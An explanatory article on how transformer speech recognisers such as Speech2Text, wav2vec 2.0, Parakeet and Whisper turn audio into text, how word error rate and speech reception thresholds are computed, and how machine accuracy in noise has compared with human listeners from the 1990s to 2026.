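# Transformer speech recognition and human listeners: accuracy on noisy and altered speech, and what the difference means for security

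## How does a transformer turn speech into text, and how is it scored?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, captions and voice assistants depend on it. Nearly all the strongest systems with published designs now use the transformer, a neural network that uses attention to relate every part of its input to every other part.

Speech recognition systems are usually compared with human listeners. People can follow a voice over traffic or across a crowded room, and for a long time machines were much worse at it. Results now vary with the model and the recording conditions. The best recent systems match or beat listeners in some noise tests and fall behind in others, and deliberate alterations that a listener barely notices can still make them produce the wrong words. A wrong word can do more harm in a command to a device that acts on speech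 than in a caption.

Any comparison between a speech recogniser and human listeners depends on how the recogniser converts sound into words and what its score measures. The conversion is easiest to see in a small model.

### One command through Speech2Text

*fairseq S2T* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) presented Speech2Text in October 2020 as one of several models in an open toolkit from Facebook's AI research group, now part of Meta. Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "turn the kitchen lights off now".

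The recording is a waveform: 16,000 measurements of air pressure a second, so 32,000 numbers in all. Speech2Text does not work on these directly. Software first cuts the waveform into overlapping windows, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the one before, and measures the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, on which a frequency of f hertz sits at

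m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700)

This makes the bands narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing, which separates low tones more finely than high ones. The software then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The result is a grid of log-mel features, here 198 windows (called frames) by 80 bands.

The software then normalises each band by subtracting its average over the whole utterance and dividing by its standard deviation. Turning up the volume of a recording adds the same constant to every log energy, so the subtraction cancels it. Background noise does not cancel, because it raises the energy in the quiet parts of the grid and barely changes the loud parts. This is one reason tests of recognisers vary the level of the speech relative to the noise and seldom vary the overall volume.

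Neighbouring frames overlap and resemble each other, so the network can work with fewer than 198. Hugging Face's *Speech2Text* documentation explains that a convolutional downsampler shortens the sequence by three quarters before the main network begins. Each of its two layers slides learned filters, five positions wide, along the sequence and keeps every second result. This leaves about 50 vectors of 256 numbers each, one for every 40 milliseconds of audio. The network also adds a pattern of numbers to each vector to mark its place in the sequence, because the attention step that follows does not otherwise account for order.

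At this point a vector depends on about 145 milliseconds of sound and on nothing outside that stretch. Self-attention, in the part of the network called the encoder, removes the limit. From each vector the encoder computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector with three learned matrices. With the queries, keys and values of all 50 positions stacked up as the matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

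Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at each position is the average of all the values under those weights. Speech2Text splits its 256 numbers among four parallel "heads", so dₖ is 64 and its square root is 8. If a query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with three keys, the scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most of the new vector then comes from the first of the three positions, wherever in the utterance that position lies.

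The encoder repeats this over 12 layers, with a small feed-forward network after each attention step. If a cough covers the vowel in "lights", the intact consonants on either side and the earlier word "kitchen" can still influence the vectors at the damaged spot through attention. How well the network uses this context depends on its training.

The second half of the model, the decoder, produces the transcript one word piece at a time. Word pieces are fragments of text from a fixed list of 10,000. Common words are on the list whole, and the model spells out rarer ones from several pieces. At every step the decoder applies self-attention to the pieces it has already produced. It then applies attention once more, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder, which is how the sound enters. Last, it assigns a probability to each of the 10,000 pieces. The probability of a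 whole transcript y given the sound x is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network to make this product as large as possible for the correct transcripts, in practice by minimising its negative logarithm, the cross-entropy loss. When Wang and colleagues tested the model, they kept the five most probable partial transcripts at each step, a procedure called beam search. The process stops when the model produces a special piece that marks the end of the sentence.

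The decoder bases each choice on the sound and the text so far. After "turn the kitchen", the text alone makes "lights" likely and "rights" unlikely, so the decoder can choose "lights" on rather weak acoustic evidence. Using the earlier text can also cause errors, because a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next, and a word that is unusual in its context needs stronger acoustic evidence to be chosen.

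The small version of Speech2Text has 12 encoder layers, 6 decoder layers and 31 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was trained on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks. The language in audiobooks differs from the way people talk to devices at home. For example, the demonstration sentence in Hugging Face's documentation says that a Mister Quilter "is the apostle of the middle classes". Wang and colleagues also used SpecAugment, which blanks out random blocks of time and frequency in the log-mel grid during training. Training therefore included speech with missing sound, but not speech with added background noise.

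LibriSpeech has two test sets, "clean" and "other", the second from noisier recordings. Accuracy is usually scored by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Wang and colleagues report a WER of 4.4% on clean and 9.0% on other for the small model. The model card, Hugging Face's *S2T-SMALL-LIBRISPEECH-ASR*, lists 4.3% and 9.0%, perhaps because its scores come from a rerun in different software. Versions with 72 million and 263 million parameters reached 3.4% and 3.2% on clean.

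These scores were respectable in 2020 but not the best. The results of Wang and colleagues include a large wav2vec 2.0 model with error rates of 2.2% on clean and 4.5% on other, half those of small Speech2Text. Speech2Text is now a six-year-old design trained only on read audiobooks, so a poor result against human listeners should not count against transformers in general.

### What other designs do when the sound is unclear

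Most speech recognisers use an encoder much like the one above. They differ more in how they turn the encoder's vectors into text, and *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compares systems that do this in different ways.

The wav2vec 2.0 model has no text decoder. It first trains on recordings without transcripts. Training hides stretches of the network's internal representation of the raw waveform, and the network learns to pick out the true content of each stretch from a set of decoys. This is called self-supervised learning because the recordings themselves provide the right answers. Developers then fine-tune the network on transcribed speech, and the initial training helps most when such speech is scarce. In tests by Wang and colleagues with only 100 hours of transcribed speech, small Speech2Text had an error rate of 15.3% on LibriSpeech clean, compared with 3.1%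 for wav2vec 2.0.

Fine-tuning uses a training objective called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of sound, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank", which stands for no letter. To read off the text, software merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks. The sequence "o o f – f f", with a dash for the blank, becomes "off". Without the blank between the two f's it becomes "of". Many slice-by-slice sequences π collapse to the same text y, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

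P(y | x) = Σ ∏ₜ P(πₜ | x), summed over every π that collapses to y

This means developers don't have to mark where each letter begins and ends in the training recordings. The drawback is that P(πₜ | x) in the formula depends only on the sound, not on any other letter of the output. The encoder uses context from the whole utterance, but nothing after it checks one letter against the next. When the sound is unclear, a CTC system tends to spell whatever is still audible, even if the result isn't a word. Developers often add a separate language model to correct the spelling, as de Oliveira and colleagues note.

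Parakeet, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a transducer. Its encoder is a variant of the Conformer, which interleaves attention with convolution. A second, smaller network processes the text produced so far, and a joining step combines the outputs of the two networks at each point in the recording. The system then either produces the next word piece or produces nothing and moves forward in the recording. The version that de Oliveira and colleagues tested also predicts how many frames to skip, which makes it very fast. Because a transducer takes the earlier text into account, it avoids many of the spelling errors of CTC. Its output also stays tied to the recording, since it can only move forward through the sound. If a stretch is unintelligible, the expected result is a missing word.

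Like Speech2Text, OpenAI's Whisper has an encoder and a decoder with attention between them. OpenAI trained it to transcribe and translate speech, using a very large collection of web audio in many languages with transcripts of uneven quality. Translation requires freedom to change word order, which the decoder has because it can attend to any part of the recording at each step. Because of the same freedom, nothing in the architecture forces the transcript to end when the speech does or to contain only what was said. When the sound gives little evidence, the decoder can continue by predicting from the text it has already produced. It may fill in a masked word sensibly, repeat a phrase over and over, or produce fluent text that nobody spoke, which researchers call hallucination.

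The error counts of de Oliveira and colleagues are consistent with this. They used 676 recordings with various levels of noise, after several noise-removal programs had processed them. Most errors were substitutions. The Whisper models made the fewest deletions and, in the loudest noise, the most insertions.

The difference in overall accuracy is harder to attribute to the output method. In a smaller set of noisy recordings without noise removal, wav2vec 2.0, which uses CTC, got 70.2% of words right, down from 96.1% on clean speech. Parakeet fell only from 97.0% to 95.0%, and a large Whisper model (Large v3 Turbo) from 98.1% to 94.1%. Training data may explain some of this gap, because Parakeet and Whisper learned from far larger and noisier collections. Whisper Base, which has the same kind of decoder as the large model, dropped to 85.4%. The output method seems to affect the kind of error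 more than the number. The methods can also be combined. When Wang and colleagues added CTC as a second training objective for small Speech2Text on 100 hours of speech, its errors on clean speech fell from 15.3% to 13.9%.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the command "turn the kitchen lights off now" comes back as "turn a kitchen light off". Two words are wrong ("a" for "the", "light" for "lights"), and "now" is missing. With S for substitutions, D for deletions, I for insertions and N for the number of words spoken,

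WER = (S + D + I) / N = (2 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 50%

Word accuracy is one minus the word error rate, here also 50%.

To count the errors, a program has to decide which output word belongs to which spoken word, and it chooses the alignment with the fewest edits. If d(i, j) is the smallest number of edits between the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the output, then

d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

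where c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are a deletion, an insertion and a match or substitution. Filling in the table from the top left corner to the bottom right gives the total for the numerator.

Every edit counts equally toward WER, whatever its effect on the meaning. "Turn the kitchen lights on now" has a WER of 17% because it contains a single substitution, "on" for "off", but that substitution reverses the command. The version with a WER of 50% would still get the lights turned off. When a recogniser controls something, WER is therefore only a rough guide to the harm its errors could cause.

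The WER can also exceed 100%. Each substitution or deletion uses up one word of the reference, so together they cannot outnumber the words spoken, but insertions have no such limit. If someone says "off" and the transcript reads "turn it all off", there are three insertions for one spoken word, and the WER is 300%. Word accuracy becomes negative when insertions outnumber correct words. This can happen in practice because an attention decoder can get stuck in a loop. De Oliveira and colleagues recorded a word accuracy of −2061% for one Whisper transcript, or more than 21 errors for each word spoken.

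A few transcripts like that can sharply lower an average, so De Oliveira and colleagues counted every negative accuracy as zero. With that rule, the accuracy of Whisper Base (the English-only version) on individual recordings correlated at 0.82 with human listeners' accuracy on the same recordings, compared with 0.32 without it. The higher figure describes the typical recording, but users would presumably also want to know about the occasional extreme failures that lower the correlation when they are counted in full.

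Formatting is another source of spurious errors. Before scoring, most evaluators run both texts through a normaliser that removes capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "um", and treats "twenty five" and "25" as the same thing. When De Oliveira and colleagues left the punctuation in, the two CTC systems, which produce none, lost about ten points of word accuracy even though they misrecognised no more words. When they scored against a machine transcript of the clean recording instead of a human one, accuracy rose by about two points, because a recogniser's output is closer to its own transcript than to a person's. Differences of a point or two between studies may therefore come entirely from scoring choices.

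The human reference transcript can be wrong too. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis corrected the official transcripts of European Parliament speeches before using them, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. One transcript had "third counties" instead of "third countries", so a recogniser that got the phrase right would have been marked wrong. When systems have an error rate of 2%, mistakes in the reference are no longer small compared with the systems' own.

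### The strongest systems of 2026

Two public rankings track current systems. One, the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), covers 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. Its English ranking for short recordings averages WER over eight test sets, including LibriSpeech and recordings of meetings, earnings calls and TED talks. The table shows a selection, with speed given as audio length divided by transcription time.

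| System | Output method | Average WER | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Attention decoder | 5.42% | 525× |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Large language model as decoder | 5.52% | 280× |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,390× |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730× |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Attention decoder | 7.44% | 146× |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2 | Attention decoder on a wav2vec 2.0 encoder | 8.14% | 66× |

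The most accurate open systems join a Conformer-type encoder to a transformer decoder, and in several, the decoder is a large language model pretrained on text alone. The highest-ranked transducer is tenth for accuracy and the highest-ranked CTC system is 34th, but both are many times faster. Whisper, still one of the models researchers use most, is far down the ranking, level with a CTC system.

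The other, more recent ranking is Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, whose current index dates from May 2026. In the autumn of 2026, Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview led it with a WER of 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 at 1.9%. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 and China Telecom's Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview both scored 2.0%. Half of the index consists of recordings of the kinds of things people say to voice agents, which Artificial Analysis keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. The other half is parliamentary speech and earnings calls.

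The order at the top deserves little weight. The whole test is about eight hours of audio, or some 70,000 words at an ordinary speaking rate, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 70 words. Six earnings calls account for a quarter of the result. The two rankings also disagree. Cohere's transcription model of March 2026, apparently the one that leads the table above, has a WER of 4.6% on the Artificial Analysis index. Whisper Large v3 scores anywhere from 4.1% to 10.1% there, depending on which company hosts it. The published model is the same, so the difference must come from the software around it, possibly from how that software cuts up long recordings. A claim about how well "Whisper" handles noise therefore applies only to the version and set-up that were tested.

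These averages can't be compared with Speech2Text's LibriSpeech scores, because the test recordings are different. Edge0's *ARK-ASR-3B*, a recent model with a Whisper-style encoder and a language model as decoder, has been tested on the same recordings as Speech2Text. Its developer reports a WER of 1.03% on LibriSpeech clean and 2.35% on other, about a quarter of the errors of small Speech2Text. These are the developer's own figures, and the test has been public for years. Srivastav and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that a system has trained on the leaderboard's test data. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* reports that the leaderboard has since gained private test sets.

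### Noise levels and the speech reception threshold

All of these rankings average over recordings as they happen to come, and say little about what happens as noise rises. For that, experimenters mix speech with noise at known levels. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the level of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

with P for average power. At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −6 dB the noise has four times the power of the speech. Lower is harder.

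Accuracy against SNR typically traces an S-shaped curve. It is near zero when noise buries the speech, rises steeply over a range of some decibels, and flattens out near the top. The usual formula is the logistic function,

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − SRT)))

where p(s) is the share of words recognised at an SNR of s, and k sets how steep the curve is. SRT is the speech reception threshold, the SNR at which half the words are recognised. When s equals the SRT the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope there is k/4.

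Experimenters seldom hit 50% exactly, so they interpolate. Say a recogniser gets 40% of the words at −6 dB and 60% at −4 dB. Half the words lies midway between the two scores, and

SRT = −6 + (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) × 2 = −5 dB

The logistic curve through the same two points also has its midpoint at −5 dB, where its slope is ten percentage points per decibel (k is about 0.41). Further out, it predicts 12% of words correct at −10 dB, 88% at 0 dB and 98% at 5 dB.

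The threshold helps because the size of a gap in word accuracy depends on the noise level at which it is measured. Suppose a listener has an SRT of −8 dB and a curve as steep as that of the recogniser above. The human-machine gap, the difference between listeners and a recogniser on the same recordings, is then 3 dB at every level of accuracy. Measured in words, the gap is 27 percentage points at −5 dB, where the listener gets 77% right and the recogniser 50%, but only about one point at 5 dB. The same pair could therefore seem nearly equal in a test with light noise and far apart in a test with heavy noise.

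The formula needs care with real recognisers for two reasons. First, the logistic curve rises to 100%, which a system that makes errors even in quiet never reaches. If accuracy levels off at 90%, the system gets half the words at an SNR about half a decibel above the curve's midpoint, given the steepness above. Second, recognisers can insert words that were never spoken. Unlike the share of words recognised, word accuracy counts these insertions as errors and can fall below zero. A recogniser that invents a lot of text in heavy noise will therefore have a worse threshold when scored by word accuracy, and a comparison with listeners is fair only if both are scored the same way.

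## How large was the gap before transformers, and how was it measured?

In the mid-1990s, the best speech recognisers often made more than ten times as many errors as human listeners. By 2017, Microsoft and IBM were disputing whether a machine had matched people at transcribing telephone calls. The early systems were hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with its own typical sounds. The later ones combined several convolutional and recurrent neural networks. None of these systems was a transformer. Researchers also changed how they measured human accuracy over those twenty years, which accounts for some of the apparent progress.

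### Six collections of speech

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) gathered the existing comparisons of machines and people on six collections of recordings, from single digits to spontaneous phone calls. For each test, he took the lowest published error rate for each. The table shows most of his results. A digit string counts as wrong if any digit is wrong, and the last row gives the share of keywords missed. The other rows give word or letter errors.

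| Material | Listeners | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Digit strings, quiet | 0.009% | 0.72% |
| Spelled letters, quiet | 1.6% | 5% |
| Queries to a naval database, quiet | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Sentences without helpful context, quiet | 2% | 17% |
| Newspaper sentences, car noise at 10 dB SNR | about 1% | 12.8% |
| Business news, good close microphone | about 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | about 24% |
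| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% |
| Keywords in telephone conversations | 7.4% | 31.1% |

Noise hardly affected the listeners. In the car-noise test, their error rate stayed near 1% from quiet down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The machine's error rate was 12.8% with an algorithm that adapted it to the noise and over 40% without one. In another experiment that Lippmann reviews, listeners got fewer than 1% of spoken digits wrong, both in quiet and with speech and noise at equal power. The recognisers' error rate rose from about 2% in quiet to 40% in noise with the best noise adaptation, and to almost 100% with none.

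The telephone conversations come from Switchboard, a collection in which strangers talk about a set topic. Much of the machine error on these conversations came from the way people talk when they aren't reading. When speakers in a similar experiment later read out transcripts of their own conversations, the machine error rate fell from 52.6% to 28.8%. Changes in the sound itself also reduced accuracy more for machines than for people. *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability* (Lippmann and Carlson, 1997) reports that people readily understand speech with everything above 3 kHz removed, or everything below 1 kHz. Recognisers trained on full-range speech became much less accurate under the same filtering.

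The results in the row without helpful context support Lippmann's conclusion that people extracted more from the sound itself and that machines relied heavily on grammar. In the naval queries, a grammar narrowed the machine's choice to about 60 possible words at each point. When all 1,000 words of the vocabulary were equally likely, its error rate rose from 3.6% to 17%. Listeners had an error rate of only 2% on nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive". The comparison is rough because the machine and the listeners were tested on different sentences.

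Several of the human error rates are based on little data. The 0.1% for naval queries comes from one listener, who missed 3 words out of 2,561. The 0.009% for digits comes from three listeners who heard only the 70 strings that earlier listeners had got wrong in a degraded version, and it assumes that they would have got the other 25,000 or so right. The 4% for telephone speech became the standard human benchmark, but Stolcke and Droppo (2017) point out in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that its source is a "personal communication" without further data.

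In some tests, experimenters also helped the listeners by letting them replay the recordings, correcting their spelling and taking a majority vote among three people. According to Lippmann, the vote and the spelling corrections could each halve the human error rate. If a result had benefited fully from both, removing them would reduce a tenfold gap to two and a half times. But the comparison also favored the machines, because Lippmann chose the best recognizer for each test, often one tuned to that material. The machines of 1997 were clearly behind, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

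### Spoken digits in noise

Sixteen years later, Meyer measured the gap in decibels in *What's the difference?* (2013). He used Aurora 2, a standard test in which speakers say strings of one to seven digits over recorded noise. Ten listeners with normal hearing, five Americans and five Germans, sat in a soundproof booth and entered the digits they heard, replaying recordings if they wished. Their 28,705 responses covered five kinds of noise, including a moving car, an airport and many people talking.

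The machine was the test's reference system, a hidden Markov model, in two versions. One had trained only on clean speech and the other on a mixture of clean and noisy speech. Meyer put the speech reception threshold (SRT) at −10.2 dB for listeners. It was 0.2 dB for the system with noisy training and 11 dB for the one with clean training. The machine therefore needed speech about 10 or 21 dB stronger, relative to the noise, to do as well as people. (Meyer's closing summary swaps the two figures, but the thresholds leave no doubt about which is which.)

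Meyer estimated the listeners' threshold by extrapolating from −5 dB, the lowest SNR he tested, with the help of an earlier study. Listeners still got about 80% of the digits right at −5 dB. The 10 dB gap does not depend on the extrapolation, though. The error ratios he reports imply that the noise-trained system got about 78% right at 5 dB, close to the listeners' score at −5 dB.

Training on noisy speech removed about 11 dB of the gap without any change to the recogniser's design. Replacing its description of the sound with one modelled partly on the ear removed roughly another 4 dB and left about 6 dB. Listeners and the recogniser also did badly in different noises, so a result for one kind of noise may not hold for another. At −5 dB, listeners got 70% of digits right in babble but 88% in subway noise filtered to sound like a phone line. At 0 dB, the noise-trained recogniser did worse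 in that filtered subway noise than in any of the other four noises.

### The dispute over human parity

Meanwhile, the WER of machines on Switchboard fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% in 2015, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had matched human performance. They tested it on a set of conversations from 2000, half of them Switchboard calls between strangers and half from CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat about whatever they like.

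To measure human performance, Microsoft added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription company "without further comment". One transcriber typed out each recording and a second corrected the result. They worked from the same short clips as the machine and did not hear the other side of the conversation. This procedure measures the error rate of professionals on an ordinary working day, as Xiong and colleagues intended.

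IBM doubted that people were this inaccurate. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three selected transcribers, who knew about the experiment, transcribe the same recordings. A senior colleague then checked their work. Each transcriber spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech and listened to everything three or four times. According to Stolcke and Droppo, the transcribers could also hear the whole conversation.

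| WER on the same recordings | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's recogniser (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |

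IBM took the best checked transcript, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as the human level and concluded that no machine had reached it. But on Switchboard, IBM's recogniser made fewer errors than two of the three transcribers before their transcripts were checked, and fewer than one of them even afterwards, so whether machines had reached parity there depended on which transcriber they were compared with. On CallHome, the recogniser made far more errors than any of the three, and only Microsoft's transcribers did worse.

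Microsoft's human figure is more useful for deciding whether to replace a transcription service, and IBM's for estimating how much of the speech a person can make out. IBM's somewhat overstates human accuracy, because the researchers picked the transcriber who had scored best on the test itself. Microsoft's system beat the transcribers by only a tenth of a percentage point on Switchboard, or about 21 words, and Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked at Microsoft, found no significant difference between the two.

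In August 2017 Microsoft reported a WER of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) conceded that human performance "falls within a range depending on the level of effort expended". They gave no new result for CallHome, where IBM had found the larger gap. The journal version of the original paper has a more modest title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and limits the claim of parity to cases with "sufficient matched training data".

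Errors in the reference transcripts affected the results more than any of these margins. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022), a linguist corrected the official Switchboard transcripts. Most of the corrections restored contractions that the original software had expanded, such as "I'm" to "I am". With the corrected transcripts, the WER of six recognisers fell by 1.7 to 2.4 points, whereas Microsoft and IBM had been arguing over less than one point. After further changes to the scoring, a newer IBM research system had a WER of 2.3%, while two paid human transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8%. The IBM system had an advantage because it received the calls already cut into utterances and most of the speakers appear in its training data. A commercial recogniser that had to process whole calls scored 4.5%.

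By 2017, machines transcribed one well-studied kind of phone call about as accurately as ordinary professional transcribers, but they were still well behind careful transcribers on calls between friends and family.

### Choices that decide a comparison

The choice of listeners can matter more than any improvement in the machine. On read newspaper sentences, Baidu's *Deep Speech 2* (2015) had a WER of 3.6%, compared with 5.0% for humans. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that these humans were crowdworkers. The listeners in Lippmann's car-noise test, who were college-educated and had replay and spelling correction, made about 1% errors on other sentences from the same newspaper. The machine would probably have lost to them. On recordings made in noisy places, it lost even to its own human baseline, with a WER of 21.6% against 11.8%, according to *Estimating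 the Brittleness of AI* (2020).

The listener's first language also matters. In one experiment that Lippmann reviews, native English speakers made 2.6% errors on newspaper sentences and Dutch listeners made 7.4%. The best American recogniser fell between the two at 5.2%, though the comparison is inexact because it was tested only on the sentences read by Americans. The effect of first language depends on the material. Meyer's German listeners did slightly but not significantly worse than the Americans, presumably because ten digits are easy to tell apart even in a foreign language.

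Letting listeners replay a recording removes errors of attention and memory. Whether to allow it depends on the question being studied, because a transcriber can go over a recording many times but nobody can replay a shout across a street. Replay isn't necessarily unfair to the machine, which also made two passes through each sentence in the car-noise test. A majority vote among listeners, which cut the human error rate from 1.9% to 0.5% in the business news test, is harder to justify as a measure of what one person can hear. In a current listening test, de Oliveira and colleagues let their 20 participants pause and replay, asked them to mark words they could not make out, and applied the same text clean-up to people and machines.

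In the 1990s, predictable sentences gave human listeners an advantage because they knew more about the language than machines did. Lippmann cites an informal game in which people guessed the next word of a sentence far better than the language models of the time. Context also helped listeners pick out keywords. They missed 12.8% of keywords when they heard little more than the word itself, and 7.4% when they heard two seconds of speech on either side, close to the best possible score of 7.2% in that test. A test with random words measures hearing more directly, but it is a weaker guide to how people and machines cope with ordinary speech.

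A machine's training data may also have included the test material or the people in it. Saon and colleagues found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the standard training data, and suspected that this explained why machines did so much better on Switchboard than on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four speakers. The machine's WER was higher for them (7.5%) than for the rest (5.9%), but the human transcribers had almost the same difference (7.7% and 6.0%), so these four were probably just harder to understand. Four people are too few to be sure, though. Familiarity with a style of speech could also help even if familiarity with a voice does not, and IBM trained its recogniser on about 1,960 hours of Switchboard-like calls and 15 hours of CallHome.

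If misspellings count as errors, a recogniser can score better than a listener who heard more of the words correctly. Suppose the sentence is "Fannie Mae and Shearson Lehman both rose". A listener hears every word but types "Fanny May and Sheerson Leeman both rose", which counts as four errors. A recogniser that has both company names in its vocabulary returns "Fannie Mae and Shearson Lehman both chose", which counts as one.

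| | WER as written | WER after spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Listener | 4/7 = 57% | 0/7 = 0% |
| Recogniser | 1/7 = 14% | 1/7 = 14% |

Correcting the misspellings changes the winner from the recogniser to the listener. These are real misspellings from the car-noise test, and its organisers corrected them. Less obvious scoring choices also change the result. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, rescored Microsoft's transcripts with their own rules, which among other things counted each contraction as one word. On CallHome, this increased the machine's lead over the transcribers from 0.3 points to 1.1, although the transcripts themselves were the same.

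This remains a problem for current systems. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) finds that ignoring the difference between numerals and written-out numbers can shift WER by up to 2% in multilingual tests. In *mu-bench* (2026), native speakers judged whether transcripts contained errors. Flagging every transcript with a WER above zero matched their judgments poorly, and the speakers found no errors in more than half of the flagged transcripts.

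Conversations have no script to use as a reference. According to *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022), a "human error rate" for them is, strictly speaking, the disagreement between two transcribers. An earlier study that Stolcke and Droppo cite put this disagreement at 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. On those figures alone, a recogniser with a WER of 5% could count as better or worse than human, depending on how carefully the transcribers worked.

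When listeners' scores are almost perfect, the gap can seem to shrink or grow depending on the measure. From −5 dB to 5 dB, the gap between Meyer's listeners and the noise-trained machine fell from 64 percentage points to 21. But the ratio of the machine's errors to the listeners' rose from 4 to 35, because the listeners made almost no errors at 5 dB.

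## Do transformers match listeners in background noise?

The largest transformers match or beat human listeners on English sentences in moderate background noise. Smaller and older models still do worse than listeners, some of them much worse. But one of the best large models no longer beat listeners in pub noise, and some systems score as mildly hard of hearing on hearing tests. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies used different levels and kinds of noise and very different groups of people.

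### A hearing test for recognisers

The Quick Speech-in-Noise test (QuickSIN) comes from hearing clinics. Killion, Niquette and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a Quick Speech-In-Noise Test for Measuring Signal-To-Noise Ratio Loss*, designed it because people with hearing aids complained most about noisy places, where only 30% of them were satisfied with their aids. A woman reads six sentences while four other people talk in the background. Her voice is 25 dB above this babble in the first sentence, and the margin shrinks by 5 dB with each sentence until the two are equally strong in the sixth. The listener repeats each sentence, and the tester counts how many of its five key words were right. A list of six sentences takes about a minute.

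The sentences are grammatical but give few clues to the next word. *Musical Experience and the Aging Auditory System* quotes "The square peg will settle in the round hole" as an example. The sentences come from the much older IEEE sentence collection, according to the National Academies' *Measuring Meaningful Outcomes for Adult Hearing Health Interventions* (2025).

The scoring takes one subtraction. Suppose a listener gets every key word right down to the 5 dB sentence and none at 0 dB. That makes 25 words, and the speech reception threshold (SRT) must lie somewhere between the last two sentences, so the best guess is halfway, at 2.5 dB. Five more words would have moved the guess down by 5 dB, so each word is worth 1 dB. With C for the number of key words correct out of 30,

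SRT = 27.5 − C

Real listeners fade out gradually, but the formula still works if the words they miss above the threshold roughly balance the ones they catch below it. According to Interacoustics, a maker of hearing-test equipment, a person with normal hearing has a threshold of about 2 dB on this test. Subtracting those 2 dB gives the SNR loss, which is how much stronger the speech has to be for this listener than for someone with normal hearing:

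SNR loss = 25.5 − C

Suppose a listener gets 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1 words right in the six sentences. The total is 23, so the threshold is 4.5 dB and the SNR loss is 25.5 − 23 = 2.5 dB. Interpolating between the last two sentences, with 60% and 20% correct, would put the threshold at 3.75 dB. That 0.75 dB difference is small compared with the test's margin of error, which Killion and colleagues give as 2.7 dB either way for a single list. A loss of 2.5 dB on one list could therefore be chance. Testers often average four lists, which should roughly halve the margin.

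Audiologists usually treat an SNR loss of up to 3 dB as normal or nearly normal, and a loss of 3 to 7 dB as mild. Slaney and Fitzgerald (2024) gave the test to speech recognisers. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes modern systems, built with millions of hours of training data, as "anywhere from normal to mildly impaired". On the usual scale, the best therefore needed about the same SNR as a person with normal hearing, and the worst needed perhaps 3 to 7 dB more. Meyer's noise-trained digit recogniser of 2013 needed about 10 dB more than his listeners. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap has clearly shrunk.

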